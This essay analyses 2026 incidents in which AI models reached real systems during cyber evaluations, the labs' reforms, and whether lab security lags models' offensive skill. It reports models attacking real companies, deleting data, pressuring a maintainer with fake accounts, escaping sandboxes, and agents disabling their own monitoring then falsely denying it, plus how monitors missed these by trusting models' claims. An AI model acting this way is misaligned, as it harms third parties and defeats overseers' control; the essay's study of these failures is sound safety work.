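OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to such access, or about one in 23,500, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

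The search missed a set of records. In August, while collecting material for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth incident that dated from January. Anthropic describes the four as follows:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
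- An internal research model broke into third-party accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

One evaluation partner had built all four tests. Each prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models therefore needed no skill to leave the test environment, only to break into the systems they found, so the incidents are better evidence about the victims' defences than about Anthropic's. The State of AI reports that two of the first three organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

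Anthropic hadn't noticed either, and the January incident went undetected for about seven months. After finding it, the company widened its search to 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most likely to involve internet access. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe, so Anthropic is unlikely to have overlooked many similar cases in its own records.

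At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A person's mistake had opened the connection, but the model's recklessness played a large part in the attack that followed.

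### Meta and the shared testing vendor

Meta disclosed something similar that summer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions that advanced models from Meta, like Anthropic's, had accessed real organisations during evaluations. The article is too brief to show whether Meta's models overcame a control or found an open connection.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that one testing vendor was involved in incidents at all three labs. This fits Anthropic's statement that one partner built its four tests. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account that the test in the Hugging Face case ran in OpenAI's own research environment. The vendor may have been involved in a different OpenAI incident, or its role may have been more limited.

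If several labs rely on the same vendor, one mistake in its standard setup can affect them all at once. Even excellent security on each lab's own network would not fix the problem, because the models run on the vendor's machines.

### The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

In July 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards off. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online, which AISI reported on 4 August. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

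The incident shows that a model with permission to use the internet may not stay within the limits of its task. It is not evidence of whether Mythos 5 could have broken out of a closed environment, because AISI had deliberately opened the connection. AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked no less often, although it often said that such an attack would be harmful when AISI asked it separately. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

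### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | How the models reached outside systems | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | They broke through controls in OpenAI's environment | Defences too weak for the models' skill, and missed warnings |
| Anthropic's four incidents | A misconfiguration left a partner's environment open | Faulty setup that nobody checked, and reckless models |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | AISI gave the model internet access | Too little control over what the model did online |
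| Meta | Unclear from press accounts | Unclear |

Only the Hugging Face case plainly shows a model's skill exceeding a lab's defences. Counting all the cases as escapes overstates how often models can defeat a working sandbox. Anthropic said that the models in its own incidents had no need to "hack out" of anything.

But misconfigurations are still evidence about security. A lab that can't reliably tell whether a test environment is closed has a weak defence against any model, skilled or not. Greater skill also makes each mistake more harmful. Mythos 5 used an open connection to get into a security company's database, while a model from two years earlier might have tried a few websites and given up.

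### Why testing with safeguards off matters

All these models, except perhaps Meta's, were working on tasks that called for hacking, with their safeguards off or reduced. Ordinary customers are much less likely to see such behaviour. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the company's three main incidents.

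Despite these results, the incidents still matter to a lab's security, because the test environment has to contain the unfiltered model. Anthropic's approved partners also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, and in August the company was still writing safety practices for these partners.

An incident requires a model that is willing to attack as well as skilled enough to do so. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Yet Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal cyber tests. Better training could therefore make incidents rarer even as models become more capable of causing them, so a year with few or no incidents would not prove that the sandboxes had become strong enough.

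Even the drop to 30% may be too optimistic. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in this experiment.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had such monitors in July but didn't run them on these evaluations. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it improved the monitors. Anthropic's results are also a reason for caution, because one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor, too, accepted the model's claims about a simulation.

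### Later disclosures by OpenAI

More cases became public in the autumn. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

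*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and tried to hack other websites, including some belonging to the US government. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). That autumn's announcements therefore mostly reflect OpenAI's controls before the reforms of July and August, and are poor evidence that the reforms failed.

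OpenAI described two later cases on 20 October. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

An agent that is allowed to edit the software around it can switch off a monitoring alarm as part of an ordinary task, much as an employee might, without breaking through any security barrier. A stronger sandbox doesn't prevent this if the agent's legitimate permissions cover the monitoring system. These cases also arose from routine instructions rather than from tests that asked for an attack.

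### What the "tens of thousands" are

In September, Mills reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These were episodes in which a model did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox, setting up a message board, getting round a guardrail or trying to avoid a monitor, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

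The total includes failed attempts. Some episodes happened in internal tests and others in the real world. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the labs. Mills's figures come from unnamed sources, who thought the total could grow.

Large numbers of tests can produce such a total even if misbehaviour is rare. In one set of experiments, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 tasks that it could solve only by escaping a sandbox, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The rate should be much lower in ordinary work, but labs run their models far more often for ordinary work than for such tests.

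METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers when The Decoder published *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's list includes agents that faked results or acted against their users' intentions, so not all 44 are escapes. The difference between 44 and tens of thousands comes largely from what each figure includes. Neither figure shows how often models defeat a lab's controls, because neither separates those cases from the rest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident was the most severe the company had seen.

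### Anthropic's changes of 31 August

Anthropic concluded that it had been relying on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before restarting them, it added a filter that checks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. If the filter finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests into stronger sandboxes.

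Outside testers who work with unreleased models and reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution, since agents often look outside the test when they get stuck.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and tells the model not to use the internet, instead of claiming that it can't.
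- A monitor that knows the rules of the exercise watches the model throughout, and a breach ends the run.

The first of these would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. The others should limit the damage if a connection stays open anyway. The third takes little effort and addresses a specific misunderstanding. Claude had read that it had no internet access, so when it found some, it could infer that the internet was fake.

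Anthropic also suspects that models become reckless partly because they train on faulty tasks that reward cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. In a month-long review in the spring, the company had flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for faults of various kinds. Better training tasks might therefore reduce the number of attacks that containment has to stop, though Anthropic doesn't claim that faulty tasks are the only cause of recklessness.

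Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR may examine records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those of the Hugging Face review, which lasted six days and covered a one-week window, and they should let METR study how the incidents went unnoticed as well as how the models behaved.

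### OpenAI's pauses and the November paper

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could run code or reach the internet. It said in August that it then restored the work one type at a time. It shut down the research model behind the attack and locked away its weights. It also began to require monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and should pause the activity if they can't.

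These measures did not prevent another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. It also reports that the kill switch failed. The escape came two months after the Hugging Face incident and less than four weeks after OpenAI published its reforms. The case lies somewhere between skill and misconfiguration, because the model had to find the gap but the filter was incomplete.

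OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document why a large training run is safe before continuing it. Work then resumed without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

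OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its new barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The results show that OpenAI's models could still get through barriers it had recently strengthened, although it is better for a lab to find such holes in a supervised exercise than in a training run.

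OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a paper dated 18 November, brings together the reforms for research, staff use and public release. Frontier training has no live internet access. If monitoring detects a model reaching the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and a separate system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must also pass a review before staff use it and another before public release.

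The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody orders the halt. In July the agents needed hours to spread through Hugging Face, so a halt at that speed would have prevented most of the damage. But no one gave the order in time, and on 27 June staff considered stopping the test and chose not to. The automatic stop is therefore the more important reform, because it relies on monitoring rather than an engineer's judgement, although agents at OpenAI have already weakened that monitoring.

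Going offline removes the route behind the worst incidents, but some research needs live websites or current software, so OpenAI has to build offline substitutes. The rule covers frontier training, not every agent that the company's staff use. Agents that do everyday work need connections and permissions, so OpenAI will have to keep relying on monitoring and the models' own restraint for them.

### Critics and the labs' answers

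Aalok Mehta's *Out of Bounds* (2026), a commentary for the US think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the Hugging Face incident exposed deep flaws in frontier labs' security practices and in the rules that govern AI. Observatorio Global UDLAP, in its own *Out of Bounds*, summarises his remedies as enforceable containment standards, a duty to report breaches that occur during testing, and stronger evaluation requirements.

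Two days after Mehta's commentary, OpenAI published its technical report, which supports much of his criticism of the company. A lab with good practices would not have given so many jobs the same credential, or continued the test after tracing an alert to it. The report is weaker evidence about frontier labs in general. Anthropic's incidents point to weak supervision of a partner, and too little is known about Meta's to judge.

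The labs answer that they have to test models without safeguards to learn how dangerous the models are, and that the protections on their released products would have caught most of this behaviour. OpenAI stresses that nobody instructed its agents to target Hugging Face, and wants governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But by the end of that month it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and both labs had called for the industry to coordinate its pace.

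Unfiltered testing is justified because a lab can't plan its defences without knowing what its models can do. But such tests also need the strongest possible containment, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic's partner had in place in July. Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off that better controls will prevent from recurring, while other executives and researchers doubt that any lab can anticipate every route a resourceful model might try. The September escape supports the second view, although it did far less harm.

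The record on reporting supports Mehta. The Australian government learned that an AI agent had been inside a public health portal only about three months after it happened, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had gone public. Both labs have since allowed more outside scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. But they work under terms agreed with OpenAI, while a legal duty to report would also apply to a lab that did not want to disclose an incident.

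## Whether the gap is widening

A gap in a lab's security can stay the same size for years. To show that it is widening, someone has to compare how fast the models' offensive cyber skill is growing with how fast the lab's security is improving. Nobody collected the public record of tests, reviews and incidents for that purpose.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, the mid-2026 essay that put labs at about SL3, argues that the gap is indeed widening. The case for this view has four premises:

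1. Models' offensive cyber skill is rising fast.
2. The rise increases the threat to labs.
3. Labs' security is improving more slowly than the threat is growing.
4. AI-assisted defence does not make up the difference.

The argument needs all four. If labs' own models repaired their systems quickly enough, for example, security could keep pace with a fast-growing threat.

### From test scores to defended networks

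Scores have risen quickly on almost every cyber test. The AI Security Institute's estimate of models' time horizon was doubling about every 4.7 months even before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rose above the trend. Models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

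Meserole thinks recent gains continue an old trend, and he bases this on a forecast from early 2025, in which researchers predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos then scored 93%, only slightly above the projection. His evidence is compatible with the premise, because skill can rise fast without a sudden jump. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so the test has little room to show a jump.

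Higher scores are less certain to carry over to networks with people guarding them. The AI Security Institute's ranges have had no active defenders, and GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at avoiding detection. If defenders have a 5% chance of catching an intruder at each step, the intruder completes a 30-step attack only about 21% of the time. A model that became better at exploiting flaws but stayed as easy to detect would do no better, unless its skill let it take a shorter route. With 15 steps, it would succeed about 46% of the time.

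Live networks provide some evidence. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught OpenAI's agents within days, but the agents needed less than 13 hours to get administrator-level access to several clusters. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities, whereas sceptics of test scores would have expected it to overestimate them.

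People can also use AI to avoid detection. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The group used models below Anthropic's top tier. A model that is easy to detect when it works alone may therefore be much harder to detect when a skilled team uses it.

None of this shows that a model could reach the weights of a well-guarded lab. In the closest case, Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business software and triggered some of its monitoring. The evidence supports the premise well for skill in general but only partly for defended networks, where it comes from a few incidents rather than a measured trend.

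Some forecasts go far beyond this evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in an essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, able to take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Martin objected that Amodei hadn't explained how the botnet would survive or escape law enforcement. But stealing a lab's model is much easier than keeping control of the internet, because a thief needs to get through only one network, once.

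### What labs now have to lose

Anthropic researchers used Mythos Preview to find two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private, and the company published them in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could publish them without giving attackers much help.

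The labs treated their December findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods.

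An intelligence service might now want to break into either lab even if it had no interest in AI. As ynet explains, states collect encrypted data that they can't yet read, hoping to decrypt it later. The labs haven't said that the weaknesses allow practical attacks, but if they do, a service that learned of them could start decrypting its years of recordings at once. Better encryption would protect new messages but not the ones it had already recorded.

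A thief could steal a written account of the findings or the model that produced them. An account may be short, which would make it as hard to protect as any other research insight. A copy of the model might rediscover the weaknesses and then find others, so restricting access to the documents helps only if the model's weights are safe too. The labs also announced the findings publicly, in consultation with the US government, so every spy agency now knows that they exist and who has them.

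Other labs may soon make the same discoveries. Two labs found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, and the joint statement notes that labs outside America also do research. If a foreign lab makes the same discoveries, its government has less reason to steal them. The findings also become less valuable as organisations adopt the new encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. The added risk of theft is probably greatest over the next year or two, before most organisations have switched.

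Demand for the models themselves is easier to document. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that AI companies based in China were using distillation to copy the capabilities of US frontier models. This shows that competitors want those capabilities, but not that they will try to steal weights, since a company that can copy a model through its outputs has less need to break in.

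Not every thief could use a stolen model. Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, said publicly there was "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves out and running in the wild, because the machines they need exist almost only in data centres. Lack of hardware would also limit a small criminal gang with a stolen copy. It would limit a government or large company with its own data centres much less, and labs are least able to stop such thieves.

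### Attackers' use of AI

Models' growing cyber skill also threatens labs by giving attackers better tools. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to coordinate operations against about 30 high-value targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Just Security quotes Anthropic's finding that the campaign produced "a handful of successful intrusions".

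By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated. AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its report, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Two cases show how far this had gone:

- A Chinese-speaking group targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. One of its automated research programmes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month.
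- A Russian-speaking criminal operation that had previously attacked hotel booking platforms moved on to AI companies. It attacked about thirty of them in around four days, hoping to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

The second case is directly relevant to labs because the attackers wanted a frontier model and AI let them target many companies within a week. They stole several providers' access keys from an AI vendor, but all their attempts to reach the unreleased model failed, and they never got into Anthropic's own systems. A lab near SL3 should be able to stop such a group, so the outcome fits the published grades.

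These cases can't show how fast the threat is growing, even though the number of targets rose from 30 in one campaign to 50 in another. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, it sees only the people who use its own models, and it may have become better at catching misuse.

The report also contains the best evidence against the premise. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit distillation. Frontier advances may not be making attackers more dangerous if those attackers use older models.

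Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, has argued that malicious groups "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. The cases in Anthropic's report support her. Her argument explains why attackers are already dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect them to become more dangerous as the best models improve.

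How offensive skill spreads over time is a better guide to whether the gap is widening. The leading open-weight models of mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. OpenAI wrote in its April 2026 cybersecurity plan that frontier cyber capability was unlikely to stay within a few American labs for long. If the lag stays constant, attackers' tools will improve as fast as the best models do, but months later. The leading open-weight models had not yet matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so nobody has seen what happens when every attacker can download that level of skill.

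The clean record of the strongest models also depends on their filters and on limits on who can use them, and someone who stole the weights could remove both. Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices. In April, outsiders used Mythos Preview for about two weeks before a tip alerted the company, although they reportedly just wanted to try it.

The premise therefore holds, though with a delay. Labs have more to lose as soon as they train a better model or use it to make a discovery, but outside attackers' tools don't improve until months later.

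### Readings of labs' security since 2024

The table lists the dated public estimates of labs' security, along with the targets that labs and outside groups have set.

| Date | Estimate or target | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SL5 not yet achievable (RAND) | The top level only |
| June 2024 | Some top labs very poorly protected against espionage (Gladstone AI) | Several labs, with no scale |
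| May 2025 | ASL-3 protection applied (Anthropic) | One lab, by its own standard |
| August 2025 | Protection against top states still years away (Nevo) | The top level only |
| February 2026 | Targeted state attacks and sophisticated insiders beyond current protection (Anthropic) | One lab, by its own account |
| March 2026 | Target: labs ready for SL5 by 2028 or 2029 (SL5 Task Force) | US labs |
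| Mid-2026 | About SL3 (*Closing the AI Security Gap*) | Frontier labs as a group |
| August 2026 | No frontier developer able to stop the attackers excluded in February (Anthropic) | All frontier labs |
| October 2026 | Target: a "strong majority" of listed improvements by July 2027 (Anthropic) | One lab |
| December 2026 | At or just below SL3 (*Financial Times*, as Faisal reports) | OpenAI and Anthropic |

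There are too few comparable assessments to calculate how fast labs' security is improving. Only two used RAND's scale, and they are about half a year apart, cover different sets of labs and come from assessors who may have worked in different ways. The scale could also hide a large improvement because it has only five levels. A lab that rose from the bottom of SL3 to just below SL4 would keep the same grade.

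Judging by the table, labs' security against the most capable states has probably improved more slowly than the threat has grown. In 2024, 2025 and 2026, people who knew the labs' security agreed that no lab could reliably stop these states, and the target dates for changing this are still at least a year away. In the same period, models went from failing most apprentice-level tasks to solving a simulated network with realistic defences. The readings don't show whether security against criminals is improving faster or more slowly than the threat from them is growing.

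Labs made real improvements in 2026, some of them large. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work, and OpenAI took its frontier training off the internet. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic already has a rule that only approved software may run, which RAND first calls for at SL4. A lab's grade might not rise until it adds the last missing control, so its grades can stay flat for a year and then jump.

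However, labs can usually change settings and reassign staff faster than they can replace hardware, rebuild facilities or vet thousands of people. If they make the easy improvements first, the rest will come more slowly, including many of the measures that would stop a state attacker.

An unchanged grade may also hide progress. The same controls deserve a lower grade as attackers' tools improve, so a lab that was at SL3 in the summer and again in December may have strengthened its controls to stay there. That depends on whether the December reviewers took AI-equipped attackers into account, and nobody has published the reviewers' methods.

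### The defenders' window

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that AI can help defenders before it helps attackers. OpenAI's April plan describes a temporary lead that democratic societies could turn into a lasting defensive advantage. In August, the two labs and more than 100 other organisations called for faster work on cyber defence in an open letter. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* quotes the letter's claim that decisive use of the "defenders' window" could make the digital world much more secure.

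When a lab gives its strongest cyber tools to trusted defenders first, they have a window to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to do this with Astra, releasing the model broadly but initially limiting its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers. How much defenders gain depends on how many flaws they repair in that time, not on how many they find.

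Brockman says he asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, and that it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and then fixed them in about an hour. Many of the issues were probably harmless on their own. A simple website with one owner is close to the easiest case, because he didn't need anyone's permission and no customers depended on it.

Brockman says that models at OpenAI check code changes before they take effect, sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, and search continuously for routes an attacker might use. He also hopes that models will write code without certain kinds of flaw and prove mathematically that software is secure. Those gains could outlast the window, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that isn't in the code. But he says OpenAI is starting to train models for this, and he gives no figures for how much more secure the company has become.

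Several experts Johnson interviewed or quoted think defenders can control most of the danger with methods they already know. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the security company SentinelOne, took the incidents seriously but criticised people for using them as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former official at CISA, said companies could restrict agents' permissions, watch what they do and detect unusual behaviour.

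Their argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody can contain capable models, but a weaker one to the claim that the gap is widening, because a lab can know what to do and still not do it. OpenAI let many jobs share one credential, and Anthropic's partner left a test environment open to the internet. If well-known controls would have prevented those mistakes, the labs were behind on basic security as well as on new kinds of defence.

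### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The best public figures on AI-assisted defence come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Partners in industry and open source use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and records them in a public ledger.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, reviewed Anthropic's ledger in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. The review also counted 4,866 more flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. Since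 September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

People are the bottleneck in both reviewing candidate vulnerabilities and fixing them. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything. They also lose time on reports they end up rejecting. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports.

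The ledger makes the defence look weaker than it is. It covers only open-source software, so it omits anything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Most of the 37,966 findings were also still unconfirmed. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 and judged 6,009 valid (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026).

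The number of fixes soon rose too. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed 629 patches by 30 November. Either maintainers worked much faster in November or their earlier repairs were entered in the ledger late. Either way, the earlier count of 15 fixes in two months was a poor guide to the long-term pace. Still, 629 is only about one in eight of the 5,087 vulnerabilities Anthropic had identified in those projects.

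Delays in fixing flaws matter more than they used to. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from discovering a vulnerability to a confirmed exploit at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. A maintainer who needed two weeks to write a fix would usually have finished in time in 2022, but now an exploit may exist before the maintainer has read the bug report.

Attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. By early November, VulnCheck had credited the company with 442 published vulnerabilities, roughly 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and had identified only two that attackers had exploited. Attackers may exploit others later.

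Flaws also have to be kept secret until they are repaired. In early November, Anthropic had about 30,600 findings that it had not yet made public. Many are probably duplicates or mistakes, but anyone who stole the list would have a guide to serious weaknesses in important software. Until maintainers catch up on repairs, finding flaws gives the lab more to protect.

### How far these figures apply to a lab

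A frontier lab has several advantages over a volunteer who maintains open-source software. It owns much of its code, can order its engineers to drop other work, and has the strongest models before anyone else. In late November, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is almost 29 times the number of confirmed patches in open-source projects, which suggests that flaws get fixed much faster when whoever finds them also owns the software and employs the people who fix it.

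The 18,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many issues Anthropic found, how serious they were and how many remain. One issue could be an outdated program on a laptop and another an open route to the weights. A lab could fix 18,000 minor issues and be no safer from state attackers if it left one serious issue unfixed. The figure is good evidence of effort and a working repair process, but it doesn't show that defence has overtaken attack.

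Labs also run a lot of software that they don't own. Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems through another company's business software, and both OpenAI and Anthropic rely on cloud companies. When outside maintainers are slow to repair a flaw, a lab may have to keep using the flawed software, disconnect it or write its own fix. The figures for the wider economy are therefore a poor guide to a lab's own code but a better guide to its suppliers.

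Repairing software doesn't stop an employee who sells secrets or a contractor who passes on a password. AI can help by watching for unusual behaviour, but during the summer Anthropic's monitoring covered only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic. Nevo adds that defenders tend to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they have to test them, get approval and coordinate with others. This delay is probably shorter at an AI lab than at a hospital, but a lab also has to make sure its defensive agents don't become a new way in for attackers.

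AI-assisted defence could therefore keep a lab's own code secure against criminals. There is much less reason to expect it to be enough against a state that can also recruit the lab's staff and compromise its suppliers.

### What stronger security costs

Hartman said that controls on agents would "inevitably involve trade-offs in capability and speed". Protecting weights involves similar trade-offs. If researchers need approval to use a model, can't take work home and have to move data between isolated networks by hand, they run fewer experiments. If this slowed a lab's research by 10%, the lab would lose about five weeks of progress in a year, which is serious when a competitor may be only a few months behind.

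The financial cost is also large, but probably easier to bear. Nevo estimated in 2025 that full-scale data centres at SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI's investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026. But a lab can't use money to recover the time it loses while it waits for secure hardware or vets its staff.

Some of the burden of stricter security falls on employees, who might leave for a lab with looser rules. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff how stricter security would affect their work, and offering counselling and flexible arrangements to those under the most pressure. It also proposes starting with the internal models that pose more risk than anything the lab has released, and protecting them against at least OC4 attackers. This would leave most of the company's work unaffected, but researchers often want to use the strongest internal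 model, so even a narrow rule could slow the lab's most important work.

Nevo also suggests reducing the cost by developing the tools for SL5 now without requiring labs to use all of them. A lab could then raise its security quickly if a new model turned out to be more dangerous than expected. The drawback is that a thief may steal the model before anyone recognises the danger.

Labs also have reason to spend less on security than would be best for everyone because, as Nevo points out, a lab suffers only a fraction of the harm from a theft. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the lab $20 billion and the rest of society $200 billion, and that a security programme would make it five percentage points less likely. The programme is then worth $1 billion to the lab and $11 billion to society as a whole. If it costs $3 billion, a lab that considers only its own losses won't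 pay for it.

Competition makes this worse, because a lab that slows down alone may lose its position to one that doesn't. Public concern and the personal convictions of staff counteract this pressure, as Anthropic's decision to move engineers off product work suggests, but they don't remove it.

### Government help and mandates

Governments can provide some things that labs can't buy. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign services are targeting a lab and how, and they can clear key staff to see this information. Lawmakers can permit deeper background checks than employers may normally run. Nevo also proposes that the US government own highly secure data centres and operate them with private partners. It would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models, since securing a site for training is harder.

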